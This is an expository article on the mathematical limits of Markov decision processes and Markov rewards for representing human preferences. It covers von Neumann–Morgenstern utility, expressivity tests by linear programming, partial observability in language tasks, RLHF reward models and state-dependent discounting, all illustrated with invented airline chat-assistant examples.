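# Limits of Markov decision processes for representing preferences, and partial observability in language tasks

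## Decision processes, preferences and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions. Before training starts, someone has to write down a decision problem: which situations can come up, what the system can do in each, what tends to happen next, and a score for how good the result is. Training then searches for the behaviour with the best score. If the purpose is to train on human preferences, the author of the problem has to make sure that the best-scoring behaviour is the one people prefer. An auditor must check the same thing for a problem that someone else wrote.

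Some preferences do not fit the Markov decision process (MDP), the format in which people usually write decision problems. Better optimisation then only brings the system closer to the wrong target, so even a perfect search can produce behaviour that people do not want.

### A conversation as a Markov decision process

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six components. The first two are a set *S* of states and a set *A* of actions. A transition function *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) assigns a number to each step, a distribution *d*₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of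 the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A traveller writes to an airline's chat assistant, "I need to change my booking." A small MDP for this conversation has three states (the request is unclear, the request is clear, the conversation is closed) and two actions (ask a question, give an answer). The numbers in this example are invented.

| State | Action | What happens next | Reward |
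|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Ask | Clear with probability 0.8, otherwise still unclear | −1 |
| Unclear | Answer | Closed | 4 |
| Clear | Answer | Closed | 10 |

The 4 is an average. An answer to an unclear request is a guess that is right 40% of the time, and it is worth 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that occurs when a policy is followed, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, one successful question followed by the answer has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the first question fails and the second succeeds, the return drops to −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible trajectories, weighted by their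 probabilities.

According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it puts more weight on early rewards; one can also read it as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. It can also change which policy is optimal. At γ = 0.9, asking until the request is clear has an expected return of about 7.6, against 4 for guessing straight away. At γ = 0.5, the expected return from asking falls to about 3.3, so guessing becomes optimal. The reward table and the traveller's opinion of good service are the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks only the table would miss the change.

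A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the state, the action and possibly the next state. Every reward in the table is of this kind, so the table cannot assign a separate reward to the second question in a row.

This matters because an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. In the example, suppose the assistant has asked twice and the request is still unclear. Its next choice cannot change the rewards already collected, and the probabilities and rewards of everything that can happen from here are the same as they were at the start. The only difference is a factor of γ², which multiplies the value of every option equally and does not change their order, so the action that was best at the start is still best.

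A Markov policy chooses actions using only the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) defines both for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where a Markov policy may have a different rule for each step because the number of steps left can matter. In an MDP, the best Markov policy does as well as the best general policy. This makes computation much easier, and *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it with making practical algorithms possible.

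Markov rewards also limit which policies the designer of a problem can make uniquely optimal. Suppose people want the assistant to ask the traveller once and, if the request is still unclear, take its best guess. That policy takes two different actions in the same state. A Markov reward over these three states can make it tie for best with "always ask" and "always guess", but can never make it the only optimal policy.

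### Preferences over lotteries

The numbers in the table were given without any derivation. In the 1940s, long before reinforcement learning, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a numerical scale from preferences alone.

Their objects of comparison are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are histories, a history being everything observed and done up to a given moment. Write *A* ≽ *B* for "*A* is at least as good as *B*", *A* ~ *B* for indifference, and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* for the lottery that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. The four conditions, usually called the vNM axioms, appear in this form in Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*:

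- Completeness: for all *A* and *B*, either *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*, or both. The person can compare any two lotteries, if only to declare a tie.
- Transitivity: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: for every *C* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change the verdict.
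- Continuity: if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, some *p* between 0 and 1 makes *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ~ *B*. There is always a break-even gamble between the better and the worse thing.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that *A* ≽ *B* exactly when the expected value of *u* under *A* is at least its expected value under *B*. The function is unique up to scale and shift, meaning that another function represents the same preferences in this way if and only if it has the form *au* + *b* with *a* positive.

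Continuity also gives a way to measure *u*. Suppose three finished conversations each end in the right answer, but the assistant asks one question in *x*₁, two in *x*₂ and three in *x*₃. The traveller likes *x*₁ best and *x*₃ least, so we can set *u*(*x*₁) = 1 and *u*(*x*₃) = 0. The traveller then chooses between *x*₂ for certain and a gamble between *x*₁ and *x*₃. If the traveller is indifferent when the gamble gives *x*₁ with probability 0.8, then *u*(*x*₂) = 0.8. The second question therefore lowers *u* by 0.2 and the third lowers it by 0.8. A scale from 0 to 100 would do equally well, because the preferences fix only the ratios of differences in *u*. On any permitted scale, the third question lowers *u* four times as much as the second.

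Not everyone accepts the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention values such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable rather than equal, and point to versions of the theory without completeness. The independence axiom met with scepticism from the start. Psychologists, especially Kahneman and Tversky, have also collected plenty of evidence that people's choices depart from the vNM pattern. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so erratic choices need not mean an irrational goal. The distinction is fair, but it helps less when people's choices are the only evidence of the goal, as is often the case in training from human feedback.

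Even if the axioms hold, the theorem only establishes that each whole history can be assigned a single number. It doesn't involve steps, states or sums. The return in an MDP is a sum of one number per step, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the number assigned to each history can be broken down this way.

The traveller is a case where the split fails. Conversation *x*₂ is *x*₁ with one failed question put in front of it, and *x*₃ is *x*₂ with the same failed question put in front again. Let *f* be the reward for the failed question and *G* the return. Under any Markov reward,

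*G*(*x*₂) = *f* + γ*G*(*x*₁) and *G*(*x*₃) = *f* + γ*G*(*x*₂).

Subtract one from the other and *f* disappears:

*G*(*x*₂) − *G*(*x*₃) = γ(*G*(*x*₁) − *G*(*x*₂)).

So the third question lowers the return by γ times as much as the second, whatever the rewards are. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, a return that ranked every lottery over these three conversations as the traveller does would have to be a rescaled and shifted copy of *u*. That would require γ to be 4, but γ cannot exceed 1, so no such return exists on these states. The traveller's growing irritation is still a coherent preference and satisfies all four axioms.

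One way around this limit is to let the reward depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. Without discounting, these rewards sum to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. This always works, but it solves little because computing the reward generally requires a complete memory of everything that has happened.

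A more modest repair is state augmentation, which adds remembered information to the state. Splitting "unclear" into "unclear, no questions so far", "unclear, one question so far" and so on allows a Markov reward to represent growing irritation. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the Markov assumption therefore loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state until it contains the past. This is true, but the designer has to know which parts of the past people care about. A count of questions is easy to add, but only after someone has thought of including it.

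### When the state is out of sight

Another simplification in the small MDP is that "unclear" is a fact the assistant can observe. More realistically, the traveller wants something definite, such as a new date or a corrected spelling of a name, and the assistant sees only the words "change my booking".

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this. It adds two components to an MDP, a set of observations and an observation function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The decision maker receives the observations but never sees the state. In the example, the state includes what the traveller wants, and the messages are the observations.

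A belief is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. After the first message, the assistant's belief might be 70% for a new date and 30% for a name correction, and a reply to a question would change these probabilities. If the model of the environment is correct, the belief holds everything in the history that an optimal policy needs. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* describes this construction as standard. However, in general nobody can compute exact beliefs and the corresponding policy for large problems.

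History matters for two separate reasons. In a POMDP, earlier messages are evidence about a hidden state, although the reward may be Markov in that state. In the irritated traveller example, the past matters because people care about it, even if nothing is hidden. Solving one problem does not automatically solve the other. Two unhelpful replies might leave the assistant's belief about date or name unchanged at 70 to 30, and a policy that depended only on that belief could not account for how many questions the assistant had asked.

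### Learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten reward with one learned from people's comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons, in which raters pick the best of two or more outputs, and use them to train a reward model, a learned function that scores text. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers output 1, with score *R*₁, to output 2, with score *R*₂, at 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₂ − *R*₁)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when output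 1 scores 2 points higher.

These scores resemble vNM utilities, but they come from different evidence. The traveller's 0.8 came from a gamble, whereas raters in RLHF compare finished texts. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters choose one text over the other, so a small difference in quality that every rater notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one on which they disagree. Averaging these scores therefore relies on the statistical model, because the vNM theorem doesn't justify it.

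The comparisons are also unreliable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, that the visual layout of the options influences the choice, and that measured preferences may not be transitive as the setting gets more complicated. In the work they cite, reward models agree with humans only about 60 to 75% of the time.

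Using rewards to represent goals rests on an assumption that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be regarded as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number, the reward. Bowling and colleagues showed that, under their interpretation of its terms, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and a fifth, which governs how the value of a future changes when one more step comes before it. Even then, the discount factor may have to vary from step to step. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, later included the reward hypothesis among the three dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), written with Ho and Harutyunyan.

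### Three claims about preferences and language

Lambert and colleagues bring all of this to bear on language models in two dense sentences, which contain three claims:

1. It is possible to modify the MDP so that it accommodates the vNM theorem, although people rarely do so in practice. The paper cites work by Silviu Pitis from 2019.
2. The Markov form is limited in what it can express. For this the paper cites a later work by Pitis, from 2023.
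3. Language requires a move to partially observed processes, and this makes it harder still to specify the problem precisely. Here the citation is to work by Abel and others from 2021.

The claims to examine date from 2023, but Lambert repeats them almost word for word in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, again separating what theory permits from what practitioners do.

All three are plausible but less precise than they look. In the 2019 work, as Bowling and colleagues describe it, Pitis adds three axioms to the original four and arrives at a discount factor that depends on the state and action. "Accommodates" could suggest a broader result, that a modified MDP can represent any preference that satisfies the vNM axioms. The example of the traveller with growing irritation has already shown why the four axioms are not enough.

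The claim about the Markov form is the best supported, but it needs a qualification because what a Markov reward can express depends on what the modeller includes in the state.

The claim about language has weaker support than its citation suggests. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes the 2021 work by Abel and others as proving that, in environments with a known, finite set of states, some preferences over behaviour have no matching Markov reward. That result concerns the Markov form and has no direct bearing on hidden states, so the claim about language needs other support. It also needs to specify who cannot see what. A model that does not know what the traveller wants faces a POMDP with a definite reward, and has to infer what the traveller wants. If the raters cannot see what happened, the reward itself is affected, because it was learned from their comparisons.

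## Stating the preferences and testing whether a Markov reward fits

We can determine whether a Markov reward fits a preference only once the preference has been written down in some form other than a reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the notation of a language and preferences over policies to what the notation refers to. A reward of 7 has no meaning of its own, and two reward tables with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank the policies alike. Someone who starts by filling in the table has skipped stating the preference, and an auditor who receives only the table has nothing to check it against.

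Most of what follows builds on *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, maximises whatever reward she gives him. The environment is a finite MDP with everything specified except the reward, which Alice chooses. A task is expressible in an environment if some Markov reward conveys it exactly. The meaning of "exactly" depends on how Alice states the task.

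### Three ways to state a task

The simplest way to state a preference is to name a single best policy, and a Markov reward can almost always represent that preference. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward is 1 whenever the system does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise.

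But a single policy describes little of what people want. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, in which a robot has to reach a goal square and stay out of a fire. If the task consists only of the best route, a robot that walks straight into the fire and a robot that never leaves the start are equally wrong, even though most people would much prefer the idle one.

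They therefore study three richer kinds of task. In the conditions below, a policy's value is its expected return from the starting state, and all policies are deterministic, assigning one action to each state.

| What Alice writes down | When a Markov reward expresses it |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | All acceptable policies have the same value, and every other policy has a strictly lower one |
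| An ordering of policies | The values of the policies follow the stated order, ties included |
| An ordering of trajectories with *N* steps | The discounted returns over those *N* steps follow the stated order, ties included |

The orderings may be partial, so Alice can leave some pairs uncompared. A looser version of the condition for acceptable policies lets them differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

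An invented example shows how much the choice between the strict and the loose condition matters. An airline's assistant always sends two messages to a traveller who has missed a connection, and each message may or may not contain an apology. The two states are "first message" and "second message", and there are four policies: apologise in both, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. Suppose people accept every policy except the last. No Markov reward can meet the strict condition, but a reward of 1 for each apology meets the loose one. With γ = 0.9, the policies are worth 1.9, 1, 0.9 and 0, so the three acceptable ones all beat the fourth. Training on this reward will produce two apologies, which is acceptable, but the reward favours two apologies over one although people did not express that preference.

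An ordering of policies carries more information than a set, and Skalse and Abate argue that it is the right thing to specify. Training in a complex environment hardly ever finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies that training does find. This is a good argument, but the ordering is hard to write down. With 20 states and 3 actions there are 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion, which is too many for a designer to order by hand.

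Trajectory orderings most closely resemble the comparisons raters make in RLHF. They suit tasks that depend on how and when something happens, such as reaching a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching an intermediate point within twenty.

Trajectory orderings are also a weaker test than they appear to be, because they contain no information about choices between gambles, which a system that acts under uncertainty makes all the time. For example, a reward of −1 per question puts the irritated traveller's three conversations in the right order, so that preference is expressible as a trajectory ordering. But no Markov reward on those states could reproduce the traveller's choices between gambles.

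### Why some tasks have no Markov reward

The explanation starts from a quantity called the occupancy of a policy. It is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ(*s*, *a*) = Pr(*s*₀ = *s*, *a*₀ = *a*) + γ Pr(*s*₁ = *s*, *a*₁ = *a*) + γ² Pr(*s*₂ = *s*, *a*₂ = *a*) + …

A policy's value is the sum of ρ(*s*, *a*) times the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) over all state-action pairs. For the policy that asks the traveller questions until the request is clear and then answers, the occupancy at γ = 0.9 is about 1.22 for asking in the unclear state and 0.88 for answering in the clear one. With rewards of −1 for asking and 10 for answering, the policy's value is −1.22 + 8.78, or about 7.6, the same figure as before.

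Value is therefore linear in occupancy. Alice assigns one reward to each pair of state and action, and a policy's value is the sum of those rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. She cannot assign a reward to a combination of actions in different states. As a result, she cannot set each policy's value independently, and Abel and colleagues remark that a reward is unlikely to put two nearly identical policies at opposite ends of a ranking.

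The simplest case that no Markov reward fits has only two states and two actions. Suppose people want the airline's assistant to apologise in exactly one of two messages, and do not mind which. Call apologising action 1 and not apologising action 2, so that policy 12 means apologising only in the first message, and write *V*₁₂ for its value. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, and 11 and 22 are not. These preferences have the structure of the logical operation XOR ("one or the other, but not both"), which Abel and colleagues use as their running example.

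The second message follows the first whatever the assistant does. Since the transitions do not depend on the action, all four policies visit the two states equally often. Let *d* and *d*′ be the discounted numbers of visits to the first and second state, and *r* and *r*′ the rewards there. Then

*V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁ = *d r*(1) + *d*′ *r*′(2) + *d r*(2) + *d*′ *r*′(1) = *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂.

If 12 and 21 are both optimal with value *v*, the left side is 2*v*. Neither term on the right side can exceed *v*, so both must equal *v*. Any Markov reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore also makes the two bad ones optimal. The loose condition fails too, because if each good policy had a higher value than both bad ones, the two sums could not be equal.

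The same problem arises when a fair coin tossed at the start chooses the policy. Whether the coin chooses between the two acceptable policies or between the two unacceptable ones, each message contains an apology with probability one half. The occupancies are identical, so the expected return is the same in both cases under every Markov reward, even though people care whether the two messages match.

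Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of transitions or discount factor would let a Markov reward express this task. The argument uses the policy improvement theorem, which implies that any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one, a sequence of such changes that starts at an acceptable policy can never reach an unacceptable one.

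It follows that in an expressible set, an auditor can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one state's action at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. Policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, and both routes between them pass through an unacceptable policy. This check is quick and needs no arithmetic, but it can only rule tasks out. The set "anything except no apology" passes it and still fails the strict condition, because setting *V*₁₁, *V*₁₂ and *V*₂₁ equal forces *V*₂₂ to equal them too.

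The check also explains a difference between two statements of the main theorem. The 2021 paper proves that, for each of the three kinds of task, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward. Abel and Ho informally make a stronger claim about acceptable sets, that every finite environment has one that no Markov reward can express. This cannot hold in an environment with a single state, where a reward can pick out any set of actions. But if there are at least two states with at least two actions in each, no Markov reward can express a set of two policies that differ in two states, so the stronger claim is nearly correct.

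The same problem occurs in larger tasks. Suppose a robot on a grid, whose state is its position, must keep moving in any one direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. They differ in every square, so on any grid with more than one square, changing the action in a single square cannot turn one acceptable policy into another, and no Markov reward ranks these four above all other policies. The desired move in a square depends on the direction the robot came from, which its position does not record.

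### Running the test

Alice can use a linear program to test whether a Markov reward fits, instead of writing a proof by hand. A linear program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. Value is linear in occupancy, so every condition in the table above becomes a linear constraint on the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues' procedure for a set of acceptable policies under the strict condition is as follows.

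1. Compute the occupancy of each acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute those occupancies too.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns and require all acceptable policies to have equal value.
4. Require each fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least a margin ε, the same for all of them.
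5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

Setting every reward to zero satisfies all the constraints with ε = 0, so the best margin is never negative. If the margin is positive, the rewards that achieve it express the task. If it is zero, no Markov reward does, and the algorithm returns failure.

An implementation also needs to bound the rewards, for example by keeping each one between −1 and 1. Doubling all the rewards doubles the margin, so without bounds a positive margin could grow without limit. The published pseudocode doesn't set any. Once bounds are added, the size of a positive margin is meaningful only relative to them.

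Comparing the acceptable policies only with their neighbours is enough, because a chain of single changes, along which value never falls, links every policy to the optimum. Under the rewards that the program returns, a chain from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because it would have to step onto the fringe and lose value. The optimum is therefore acceptable. A chain from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must then cross the fringe, so the policy it started from is worth no more than some fringe policy, which is worth less than every acceptable one. Checking only neighbours saves a great deal of work, since an acceptable policy has at most |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) of them, where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions.

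For the task of apologising exactly once, the occupancies at γ = 0.9 are:

| Policy | First message, apology | First message, none | Second message, apology | Second message, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (acceptable) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 21 (acceptable) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 11 (fringe) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 22 (fringe) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The program requires *V*₁₂ = *V*₂₁, *V*₁₁ + ε ≤ *V*₁₂ and *V*₂₂ + ε ≤ *V*₁₂. Adding the two inequalities gives *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂ + 2ε ≤ 2*V*₁₂. The right side equals *V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁, which, from the rows of the table, equals *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂ for any rewards. So 2ε ≤ 0, the best margin is zero, and the task is not expressible.

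If instead only policy 12 is acceptable, the apology has to come in the first message. The fringe is unchanged, but the equality constraint disappears. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best choice gives 1 for the wanted action in each message and −1 for the other. The three policies are then worth 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, so the margin is 1.8 and the task passes.

Orderings are simpler because each stated comparison adds its own constraint and no fringe is needed. For trajectories, the discounted count of each state and action along each one replaces the occupancy.

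### What the test costs and what it assumes

Abel and colleagues prove that their algorithms run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input includes Alice's description of the task, and an ordering of policies can be as long as the list of all deterministic policies. With 20 states and 3 actions, that list contains billions of policies, which the algorithm would have to read.

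The efficiency also depends on allowing the rewards to be any numbers. If Alice restricts them to a finite set, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

The proof encodes a logic problem as a reward problem. It builds an environment with a single decision, after which the process ends at random in one of several end states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Two end states stand for a true-or-false variable and its negation. The constraints require an even gamble between them to be worth more than 0 and less than 1, so exactly one of the two must have reward 1. A clause saying that at least one of three statements is true becomes an action that leads to the three matching end states with equal probability and must be worth more than 0. A fast test for whether a reward fits the constraints would therefore solve a version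 of the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Alice can look for a single reward that works in several environments by putting all their constraints into one linear program. But even if a reward can express the task in each environment separately, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

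The paper's example has two environments with the same two actions. In the first, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it. In the second, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies are the same in both environments, but they keep the agent in one state in the first and in the other state in the second. A single reward that depends only on the state would therefore have to favour opposite states. This conflict goes away if the reward may depend on the action, since Alice can then reward the wanted action directly. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for action-dependent rewards too.

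Suppose, for example, that two apologies are best, one is second best whichever message it is in, and none is worst. For apologising only in the first message to tie with apologising only in the second, the gain in reward from an apology in the first must be *d*′ times the gain from one in the second, where *d*′ is again the discounted number of visits to the second state. If the second message always goes out, *d*′ is 0.9. If half of all travellers leave after the first message, it is 0.45. There is a reward that fits each case, but a reward that fit both would need both gains to be zero, and then apologies would make no difference. So Alice needs to know how often travellers leave before she can set the rewards correctly.

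The paper states the assumptions behind all of these results. The environment is finite, Alice knows its transition probabilities, and the agent observes the state. Rewards and policies are deterministic, and the discount factor is part of the environment. Only the value from the starting state counts, and the results don't cover how a reward affects learning speed. Rewards given by real people may not be Markov. Abel and colleagues cite work by James MacGlashan and others, who found that people's rewards tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current state.

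A deployed chat assistant meets hardly any of these conditions, because there are too many possible transcripts to list and nobody has reliable probabilities for what users will write next. More realistically, a designer who suspects that a requirement involves memory can reduce it to a few states, as with the two messages above, and run the linear program on that simplified model. A zero margin there is a strong warning about the full system if the full system's reward depends only on what the simplified model's states record. A positive margin is weaker evidence, since the simplified model may omit whatever causes the problem.

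### Experiments with random tasks

Abel and colleagues also ran the test on many small random tasks to find out whether failures occur only in contrived examples. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many were expressible. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied six things in turn: the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the set, which is roughly how much its policies differ from one another.

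In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. Many sets failed the strict condition but passed the loose one. The share of expressible sets fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and most strikingly as they became more spread out. The theory predicts this last trend, because a reward that makes two very different policies optimal usually makes many mixtures of them optimal too. The authors caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

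Another reason not to read the percentages as estimates for real goals is that the sets were random. Two policies drawn at random usually differ in several states, and by the single-change argument such a pair always fails, so we should expect failures among random sets. People's goals have more structure. Many amount to a list of allowed actions for each state, which is the easy case, while others, like apologising once, involve the kind of dependence that causes failures. The experiment doesn't measure how common each type of goal is.

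A second experiment trained a system on a reward designed by the linear program, using Russell and Norvig's grid with a slip probability of 0.35. When the robot slips, it moves at right angles to the direction it chose. The acceptable set held two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, both choose a move that cannot end in the fire even after a slip, and they rely on slipping to make progress. The experiment compared the designed reward with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The system learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Results were averaged over 50 runs of 250 episodes each.

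With the designed reward, the robot soon learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and ended up slightly short of a perfect match. But the usual reward could not have beaten the designed one, because performance was measured by similarity to the acceptable set, and the designed reward came from that same set. Abel and colleagues note that the two rewards convey different objectives and that neither is necessarily better. The more useful finding is that an ordinary learning algorithm could use a reward built purely to satisfy the constraints, which the theory does not guarantee.

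### Whether goals should be policies at all

Bowling and colleagues object to starting with a policy. If the goal is already a policy, they argue, an intelligent system only has to carry it out or express it in another form, and surely intelligence involves more than that. They prefer to start with histories. People care about what happens, and they prefer one policy to another because of the histories it makes likely in a given environment.

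One of the failures in the 2021 paper then no longer counts as a limit of rewards. In that example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in a second state that it never reaches. No reward can rank it above the policy that takes action 2 in both states, because the two policies behave identically in every state they reach. For Bowling and colleagues, neither policy can be preferred to the other, because both produce the same distribution over histories.

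That seems right for a fixed environment, but the preference can still be reasonable. An auditor may care a great deal about how an assistant would respond to a request that never comes up in training, especially if it might come up later. A reward on training histories is therefore the wrong tool, and the auditor would have to change the environment so that the request comes up.

The XOR failure remains after the move to histories. People prefer a second message with an apology if the first had none, and one without an apology otherwise, so the first step reverses their preference between two continuations. Under a Markov reward, as in the irritated traveller's case, an earlier step only multiplies the difference between the continuations' returns by the discount factor, so it cannot reverse the sign. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of their fifth axiom, which rules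 out such reversals.

Whether a Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction depends on where the robot can start and whether it slips. If it starts in one known square and never slips, "always right" and "always up" pass through different squares after the first move. The designer can then reward moving right in the squares to the right of the start, moving up in the squares above it, and so on. Under this reward the robot does best to choose a direction and stick to it. The reward cannot rank "always right" above a policy that differs from it only in squares the robot never visits, but Bowling and colleagues would not ask for that. If the robot slips or can start anywhere, the routes overlap and its position no longer shows its direction, so a Markov reward fails even by their standard.

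In a plain-language account of the same work, also called *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the routes overlap without any slipping. A robot in the corner of a grid has to go all the way round an obstacle, clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes use the same squares in opposite directions. A reward that makes both routes optimal must also make moving in either direction optimal in each square along the way, so it cannot penalise a robot that turns back halfway.

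After the objection, the remaining cases are those in which the right action depends on something the state leaves out. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple way of constructing a richer state resolves the XOR case. For the airline's assistant, splitting "second message" into two states, according to whether the first message contained an apology, is enough. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for a plain second message after an apology or an apology after a plain first message, and 0 for everything else. For the robot going round the obstacle, the state would have to include its direction of travel. Either change creates a new environment with more policies, so Alice must restate the task in terms of the new states before she can rerun the test.

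## Changing the discount factor to fit utility theory

A designer can also make a Markov reward fit a preference by changing the discount factor instead of enriching the state. A standard MDP multiplies everything after a step by the same γ, regardless of the state or action, which is a strong assumption about what people want. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives the form of discounting from axioms about preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility. The resulting discount factor depends on the state and action and may exceed 1.

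### A preference that no fixed discount fits

Pitis imagines an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. A designer gives these utilities to seven plans:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 |
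| Start in the middle, jump down after one step | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start high, take one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

None of these preferences looks irrational. The low path is the best place to be, and reaching it later is worse. An agent that will never reach it is better off on the high path than on the middle one.

An MDP whose three states are the three paths and whose discount factor is 0.9 cannot reproduce these numbers. Adding one step on the middle path before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Adding one step on the high path before a plan worth 70 gives a plan worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. An agent that stays on one path forever collects the same reward at every step, so the MDP values the middle path at −20 and the high path at −30. The designer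 wanted values of 0 and 50, so the MDP also ranks the two paths in the wrong order.

Choosing another fixed discount factor does not help. For any γ below 1, the reward per step is 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The difference is 10(1 − γ), and its discounted sum over an infinite walk is exactly 10, so the middle path's value in the MDP always exceeds the high path's by 10.

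The problem arises after the first step of delay, which lowers the total by 10 points on either path. In the designer's utilities, further delay lowers the high path's total by less and less as it levels off at 50, while the middle path's total falls towards 0. A fixed discount makes both totals fall along the same curve, so they stay 10 points apart.

### Why Pitis compares prospects

To apply the vNM axioms, one has to decide what the lotteries are over. Raters in RLHF usually compare trajectories, but Pitis objects that a trajectory shows only how chance turned out. Suppose the airline's assistant guesses that a traveller wants a new date and happens to be right. A rater could reward the good outcome or mark down the gamble, and the transcript gives no basis for choosing between them. If a trajectory nearly reached a difficult situation, the rater would also have to assume how the system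 would have coped.

Comparing policies doesn't help either, because the ranking can depend on the starting state. One policy may handle bookings well and refunds badly, while another does the reverse, so we can't say which is better until we know which request has come in.

Pitis therefore compares prospects, each of which is a starting state together with the policy followed from there, before any chance events are resolved. He assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and calls this Markov preference. The task of apologising in exactly one of two messages violates this assumption.

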